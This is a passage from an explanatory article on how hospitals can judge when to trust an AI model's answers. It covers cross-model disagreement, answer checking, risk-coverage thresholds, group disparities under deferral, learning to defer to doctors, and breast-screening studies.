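A hospital rarely has a second doctor available for every new case, but it can easily ask a second model. In the X-ray example, though, the doctors' verdicts define q, not a model's answer. Agreement between models is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes.

Asking the same model again is the weakest check. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by 15 language models. Repeated estimates from one model varied independently around that model's own average for the question, but different models' averages tended to be wrong in the same direction. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. If the errors had been independent, averaging 15 models would have reduced them by a factor of 3.9. On one set of questions,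 averaging did not reduce them at all.

An *ensemble*, usually several networks of the same design trained from different random starting points, has a similar weakness. The eight networks in the CIFAR-10H test gave a variance of 0.014 on both versions, although their actual error almost tripled. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such methods, gives an artificial example in which all the networks have the same bias. Because they agree, the ensemble shows little uncertainty about the model and counts the error as chance in the outcome.

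*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a calibration test for these uncertainty estimates themselves and finds large differences between methods with similar predictive performance.

Disagreement is more informative when the models come from different developers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, the other models still disagreed significantly more with the wrong answers than with the right ones. Disagreement was a weaker signal when the model was already inconsistent, and it was most useful for tasks with a single correct answer. The comparison models also need to be about equally good, since disagreement with a much worse model is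 weak evidence of an error.

The second model can check the first model's answer without writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measures the probability that the second model assigns to the first model's answer. In one case, Llama-3-8B confidently but incorrectly answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and Qwen2.5-7B gave that year a low probability.

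On MMLU, the second model's surprise separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The gain depended heavily on the pair of models. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B on MMLU, the AUC rose from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.90. When Qwen-7B checked Llama-1B on trivia questions with supporting text, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.69.

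### When every model is wrong

As with the two reconciled models, a comparison can't reveal an error that every model makes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all of them were wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions, and on the same 6 of 200 in a harder set. Both shares are about 3%, much higher than one would predict from the average correlation between two models' errors. The exact size of the excess is uncertain because it depends on so few questions.

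When several models get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, so agreement can be misleading too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

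*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. When more accurate models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer. So as models improve, agreement between them may become less useful for catching the mistakes they still make.

Suppose a second model agrees with all 900 right answers in the 1,000-case example and with 60 of the 100 wrong ones. Acting only when the models agree would reduce the error rate from 10% to 6.3%, a much smaller improvement than two independent models would give.

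### Distance from the training data

Another common warning sign is an input unlike anything in the training data. Detectors for such inputs usually rely on the model's uncertainty or on how far the input's internal representation is from those of the training cases. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither measures unfamiliarity. The model can be uncertain about a familiar input because it is ambiguous, and an input can be far from the training cases without being a new kind of input. They found that larger models, more data and better estimates of model uncertainty did not solve the problem.

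The unusual photographs in CIFAR-10H suggest that a detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch some errors, but even a perfect one could miss others. The 200 hard cases, for example, could all be of a common type that appeared thousands of times in the model's training data, in which case the detector would not flag them. It might also send easy cases to a doctor only because they came from a new scanner.

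### Checking the answer

Some answers can be checked without knowing anything about the model. If a model factors 8,051 as 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check. After that, it no longer matters whether the model's confidence was 60% or 99%, or how often it is wrong about other numbers.

Complexity theorists describe such checks by two properties. As *MIP\*=RE* (2020) explains, a proof system is *complete* if every true statement has a proof that the checking procedure accepts, and *sound* if the procedure accepts no proof of a false statement. Soundness applies to each statement separately, a guarantee that calibration lacks. Interactive versions, in which the checker asks random questions, allow some chance of error, but that chance comes from the checker's random choices and is small for every false statement.

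*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes language models that Amit and colleagues trained to prove their answers to a fixed checker. Soundness, meaning that the checker rarely accepts a wrong answer, must hold whatever the model does, but researchers measure the model's success at convincing the checker only as an average over inputs. A model that does badly on some kind of question will therefore fail to produce a proof, and a hospital or company could defer those cases, which is much safer than a confident error. However, *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that this approach relies on checkers designed by hand, and nobody knows how to write one for "this shadow is a tumour".

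Software tests can give assurance about a program's average performance or about a single output. If a sorting program passes 1,000 random tests, the rule of three supports an average failure rate below about 0.3% on similar inputs. The program can also check that each list it produces is in order and contains the same items as the original, which verifies that particular result even if the input is unusual.

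In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean check every step of a proof written in a formal language. This check certifies the formal statement, which may differ from what somebody meant to prove. According to *FaithSieve* (2026), a translation into Lean can leave out an assumption, reverse an implication, weaken the conclusion or substitute a different statement that is provable.

The type of number is a common source of error. *AIProver* (2026) instructs its model to choose the type at the start and to keep subtraction consistent with it. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the statement "a − b is never negative" has a valid proof for natural numbers, although it is false for ordinary subtraction.

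Even the statements in standard test sets can be faulty. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) sorts their defects into categories, one of which covers problems that were already ambiguous or false in plain language. So someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended claim. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) tests whether language models can do this. In its simplest version, the model gives a one-word verdict, "aligned" or "misaligned". That verdict is also a prediction, and a reviewer who is right 99% of the time overall may be much less reliable on an unusual theorem.

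## What guarantees can a deferral rule have?

A hospital that doesn't want a doctor to read every scan needs a rule for which of a model's answers to accept and which cases to defer to a doctor, because most diagnoses can't be checked the way a factorization can. Statistical methods can limit how often the accepted answers are wrong. This limit is usually an average over all accepted cases, so the errors can still fall mostly on a few patients.

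### The risk–coverage curve

Models that can decline to answer perform *selective classification*. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) describe these models by two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the system accepts the model's answer, not how often a prediction set contains the truth. *Selective risk* is the error rate among the accepted answers. Lowering the confidence threshold for accepting answers raises coverage and usually raises selective risk. The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold.

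In the 1,000-case example, every case has the same score, so a threshold can only accept all of them, with a 10% error rate, or none. The improved model that recognizes 100 of the 200 hard cases could also accept just the other 900, with a 6% error rate. Someone who recognized all 200 could accept just the 800 easy cases, with a 1% error rate.

Recalibration that preserves the ranking of cases does not change the curve, so a badly calibrated model can have a better curve than a well-calibrated one.

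### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a hospital wants at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong. It could take labelled cases that the model has not seen and pick the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. But the observed error rate is a noisy estimate, so the true rate would often be above 5%. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use a stricter procedure, shown here with 95% confidence:

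1. List the possible thresholds in advance, from the highest to the lowest.
2. At the highest threshold, count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Find the upper bound, which is the highest true error rate that would produce so few errors at least 5% of the time.
4. If the bound is at most 5%, move to the next threshold. Otherwise stop, and use the last threshold that passed.

| Threshold | Accepted cases | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
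|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 450 | 14 | 3.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.85 | 600 | 24 | 4.0% | 5.6% |

In this invented example, the hospital would use 0.90. The observed error rate at 0.85 is below 5%, but a true rate of 5.6% could plausibly produce it.

Testing many thresholds normally increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this. The procedure can end with a threshold that is too low only if the highest threshold with a true error rate above 5% passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead search for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, and they make each test stricter to account for the number of tests.

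They applied their method to a network with about 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With a target error rate of 1%, the rule accepted 79% of new images, and the network misclassified 0.92% of those. They stated 99.9% confidence that the error rate would stay within this target, but the published figures don't seem to support that. They correspond to about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted calibration images. With those counts, the upper bound on the error rate at 99.9% confidence would be about 1.5%, and a bound of 1% would hold with only about 88% confidence.

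Jung and colleagues tested their procedure on language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. A cheap model judges first, and a stronger one takes over if the first is not confident enough. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. The table shows the results for summaries of online posts, where the target was 90% agreement with the majority of human judges. Each rule ran on 1,000 random splits of the data, with 500 calibration cases in each.

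| Rule | Comparisons accepted | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4's answer if its confidence is at least 0.9 | 90% | 42% |
| Accept GPT-4's answer above the lowest threshold with under 10% observed errors | 58% | 48% |
| Three models with tested thresholds | 56% | 91% |

The requested confidence was 90%, so a 91% success rate matches the theory's prediction. The success rate also stayed above 90% when the calibration and test data contained answers from different chatbots, a fairly mild change. The middle rows show the results of relying on the model's confidence, or a noisy estimate, without correcting it.

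*Conformal risk control* extends conformal prediction from prediction sets to other kinds of error. Its basic version applies to losses that can only fall as the threshold rises. The share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong has this property, but selective risk does not. The hospital can lower the threshold as long as (k + 1)/(n + 1) stays within the limit, where k is the number of the n calibration cases that are accepted and wrong. With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, it can allow nine such errors.

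This guarantee is weaker because it averages over possible calibration sets, as marginal coverage does, and because it counts errors as a share of all cases rather than only the accepted ones. If the hospital accepts only 5% of its cases, an error limit of 1% of all cases allows up to 20% of the accepted answers to be wrong.

### When acceptance depends on other patients

A hospital might accept the model's 50 most confident answers each day instead of using a fixed threshold. Whether it accepts the answer for a given patient then depends on who else had a scan that day. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) shows how to build prediction sets that have the promised coverage among the selected cases, even under complicated rules like this one.

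For each calibration case, the method swaps the case with the new patient and checks whether the rule would then have selected the case. The cases that pass form a *reference set*. Given that the hospital selected the new patient, the patient is exchangeable with the cases in the reference set, so the method can compute the prediction set from the errors on those cases in the usual way. The proof requires that all the cases be exchangeable before selection and that the selection rule ignore the order of the calibration cases.

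Without such a correction, coverage among selected cases can be very poor. Jin and Ren cite an analysis of drug-discovery data in which the prediction sets were supposed to miss the truth 1% of the time. More than 30% of the sets that contained only "active" were wrong, though the miss rate over all compounds could still have been 1%.

If the hospital then acts only on prediction sets that contain a single diagnosis, it has selected again, and the guarantee covers those cases only if the selection rule already includes this step.

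### What an error rate of 1% can hide

Suppose a hospital accepts 10,000 answers and 1% of them are wrong. All 100 errors could be in one group of 400 patients, such as those with a rare kind of implant. The error rate would then be 25% for those patients and zero for everyone else. If a doctor checked 1,000 of the accepted answers at random, they would find about ten errors, as expected. The hospital would notice the pattern only if somebody compared patients with and without the implant.

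Deferral can even concentrate errors in particular groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets where the right answer usually occurs with an irrelevant feature. One contains chest X-rays of patients who may have fluid around a lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes and other devices. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no device, who may not have been treated yet. If the model is confident that these patients have no fluid, deferring the uncertain cases does not remove those errors.

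Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models deferred more cases, but the results for the worst group varied:

- For hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell.
- For the X-rays and two other datasets, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- For sentence pairs, accepting half the cases raised it from 65% to 75%, while accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

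Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions of confidence, deferral raises accuracy in groups where the model is mostly right and lowers it in groups where the model is mostly wrong. They also compared each rule with a hypothetical rule that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chooses them without regard to group. The worst group did substantially worse under the real rule. Training the models to minimize the loss in the worst group removed most of this gap, but it requires knowing each training case's group.

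Later results are more mixed. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, repeated this comparison with three models that match images to text descriptions. On a dataset of birds against land or water backgrounds, one model had an error rate of 28.1% in the worst group when it accepted about 80% of the images, compared with 22.7% under the imaginary rule. The excess was statistically clear in five of six combinations of model and prompts. There was no clear excess on a dataset of everyday objects in six settings.

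Sahoo and colleagues also tried another confidence score. On the birds, it cut the gap between overall coverage and coverage in the least accepted group from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6. But on the everyday objects, it raised the worst group's error rate by 5 to 7 points, so changing the score is not a general remedy.

Deferring more often for some groups can also burden them. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that abstention is not neutral, because models tend to be more uncertain about under-represented groups. Patients in those groups may wait longer for a doctor, even if the rule protects them from the model's errors.

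### What an unreferred patient can rely on

The table lists four possible guarantees for a patient whose scan no doctor will read because the hospital accepted the model's answer. They are ordered from weakest to strongest, with an error limit of 1%. The data column gives the smallest number of cases that could support each guarantee, assuming no errors among the accepted ones.

| Guarantee | What it means for this patient | Minimum data | What breaks it |
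|---|---|---|---|
| Over all cases | Very little, because the error rate among unreferred patients can be far above 1% | 99 cases | A change in patients, equipment or disease |
| Over accepted cases | Unreferred patients have an average error rate of at most 1% | 299 accepted cases, for 95% confidence | The same changes, including a new mix of otherwise unchanged groups |
| Within listed groups of accepted cases | The average is at most 1% in each listed group the patient belongs to | 299 accepted cases per group, or 597 each for 20 groups at once | A change within a group |
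| For each case | The error rate is at most 1% for patients with exactly this file | Many outcomes for the same file, or a strong assumption | A false assumption |

(The guarantee over all cases is the one from conformal risk control.)

The example with 400 patients shows why a change in the mix of cases matters. If that group grows from 4% to 8% of accepted cases, the overall error rate doubles to 2%, even though the model is no worse for any patient. A guarantee within each group would still hold after this change, but it could fail if a new scanner made the model less accurate within a group.

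Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested the stronger guarantee on school science questions, with a target error rate of at most 10%. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded this limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of easy and hard questions. With separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions, it never exceeded the limit for two of the three models when the mix stayed the same, but far fewer answers were accepted.

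| Model | Accepted with one threshold | Errors | Accepted with group thresholds | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85% | 7.0% | 48% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 6.7% | 48% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29% | 5.4% | 8% | 2.5% |

These groups would not protect against hidden overconfidence, because Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the model's own score. Two questions with the same score always fall in the same group, even if one is much harder. When they used another model to define difficulty, the single threshold still failed after the mix of questions changed, so that failure doesn't depend on using the model's own score.

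As with conditional coverage, no useful deferral rule can guarantee a low error rate for each case without assumptions. The exceptions are cases where somebody can check the answer directly and cases that recur often enough for somebody to count the outcomes.

### Safe on healthy brains

A change in population can make a dangerous model look safe. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models (3 to 27 billion parameters) whether slices from brain scans showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. Each model also stated its confidence. The slices came from patients treated for brain tumours and from healthy volunteers.

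For the patients, no threshold on any model's confidence gave an error rate of 5% or less, even when the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the right answers. When an error rate of 10% was allowed, Gemma-4-12B could accept 24% of the slices and the other models at most 2.5%. Gemma-4-12B stated an average confidence of 97% both when it correctly reported an abnormality and when it reported one that was not there.

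On healthy volunteers, InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% target without deferring anything, but it found only 42% of the abnormal slices in the patients. Qwen2.5-VL-7B met a 20% target on the volunteers but found only 4% of the patients' abnormal slices. A model that nearly always answers "no tumour" makes few errors on healthy people, so testing a deferral rule on them favours the models that miss the most tumours.

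For two models, with up to 20% errors allowed, accepting every "tumour" answer regardless of confidence covered more of the patients' slices than any confidence threshold did. These are fairly small models, and only their stated confidence was tested, so other models or scores may do better. The population effect would remain, because it comes from the mix of cases.

### Predicting the doctor's mistakes

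Since doctors make mistakes too, a deferral rule can also learn from their past decisions, an approach called *learning to defer*. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train the classifier and the deferral rule together, using only examples of the expert's decisions. The system is penalized if the model is wrong on an accepted case or the expert is wrong on a deferred one.

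The rule must then estimate two conditional probabilities, and averages can hide differences in both. Suppose doctors would be right on 92% of the 1,000 cases, including 98% of the hard ones and 90.5% of the easy ones. The model is right on 90%. If doctors' time were free, a rule that uses only the score would defer every case, with 80 expected errors. Deferring only the hard cases would leave 12 errors, 8 by the model and 4 by the doctors.

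*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; a version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) presents CoDoC, a score-only deferral rule. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. From these it estimates how accurate the AI and the clinician are at each score, smoothing the estimates because data are scarce. It then defers to the clinician at the scores where it estimates the clinician is more accurate.

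In a simulation using past records from British breast screening, CoDoC either relied on the AI or deferred to the usual process, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC found as many cancers as the usual process with 25% fewer false alarms, and readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The test set had 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer confirmed within 39 months.

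The same study shows the limits of deferring based only on the AI's score. For women over 70, the AI gave significantly more false alarms than a human reader. CoDoC deferred more of these women's scans without knowing their ages, but still did not match the reader. In screening for tuberculosis, CoDoC improved on three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted a very flexible rule directly to the test data and still gained almost nothing. These two systems were much better than the radiologists, and their scores did not identify the cases where a radiologist would have helped.

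Researchers often test learning to defer with simulated humans, but Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, each checked for 14 kinds of finding. The AI alone and ordinary learning to defer were each right 92.0% of the time, and the radiologists 91.9%. When the rule could also choose to show the AI's output to the radiologist, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases deferred. The study combined the radiologists' opinions into one, so it doesn't show how well the rule would work with a single doctor.

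The type of finding mattered more than the AI's output, which is the most relevant result for hidden overconfidence. The best kind of rule also gave 97.5% using only the type of finding, compared with 96.8% using only the AI's output.

A rule that predicts doctors' mistakes can also go out of date as the doctors' behavior changes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that when radiologists diagnosed blood clots in the lungs, their disagreement with an AI system fell sharply in the first two years after they began using it. They may have learned when to trust it or become too willing to agree. In either case, data from before the system's introduction would give a wrong estimate of their later performance.

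### Results from breast screening

Clinics have begun to leave some scans unread by radiologists. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports on a prospective study, also in *Nature Medicine*, in which radiologists did not read the mammograms that an AI classed as low-risk, about two thirds of the total. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the share of women called back for more tests rose by nearly 15%.

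That is good evidence of a benefit to the screened population. It doesn't show how many cancers were in the unread mammograms, because those are found only later, through symptoms or at the next screening. To learn whether the cancers are concentrated in one group, the researchers would need to follow up the women whose mammograms went unread and compare them by age, breast density and other features.

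In a German programme with 463,094 women, radiologists could choose whether to use AI support. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Double Mammogram Reading Improves Detection Rate* (2025), the detection rate was higher with AI and the recall rate was unaffected. But the programme tested doctors working with AI, so it is weaker evidence about leaving scans unread by a doctor.

### Deferring a whole category

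A hospital can also defer every case in a known hazard category, whatever the score. *Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment*, a small study at one hospital, suggests that radiologists should consider confirming the result for women with symptoms or earlier mammograms, even if the AI finds nothing. The AI in that study could not use symptoms or earlier mammograms.

A rule that refers all patients in a known high-risk category to a doctor prevents automated errors for every patient it correctly identifies. It needs no estimate of the error rate, and it still works if the model becomes overconfident in that category. However, it does nothing about hazards that nobody has recognized, and the doctor can still be wrong.

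Whether the rule is worth using depends on how accurate doctors are compared with the model in that category. Suppose doctors misread 5% of the 400 scans in the group.

| | Model's errors | Doctors' errors | Effect of deferring all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 errors fall in this group | 100 | 20 | 80 fewer errors, at five readings each |
| Errors are spread evenly over all 10,000 cases | 4 | 20 | 16 more errors |

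If missing one cancer is as bad as having a doctor do 1,000 more readings, deferring the whole category to the doctor is worthwhile when the model's error rate is more than 0.1 percentage points higher than the doctor's. But where the model is more accurate than the doctor, as with the two strongest tuberculosis systems, the rule isn't worthwhile no matter how little weight a reading is given.

The case for a category rule is strongest when the category is rare. To show that the model's error rate is below 1% for a group that makes up one in a thousand accepted cases, a hospital would need a random sample of about 300,000 accepted cases. Deferring the group would add only ten readings for every 10,000 accepted cases. The hospital could therefore defer these cases by default until it has enough evidence to stop.

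The share of patients sent to a doctor grows quickly as the hospital adds categories. Ten unrelated categories that each include 5% of patients would together cover about 40% of all patients. The hospital would also have to choose its threshold again for the remaining cases, because removing whole categories changes the population the threshold applies to.

Even with a good list of categories, a hospital has to keep checking a random sample of the accepted cases to discover new hazards or changes in its patients. According to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026), most radiology departments lack the staff and infrastructure to evaluate their AI systems continuously. It also warns that trainees who read fewer routine scans may not develop the same judgement. If so, the doctors who receive the deferred cases could become less reliable, and a rule based on today's doctors would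 defer too often.
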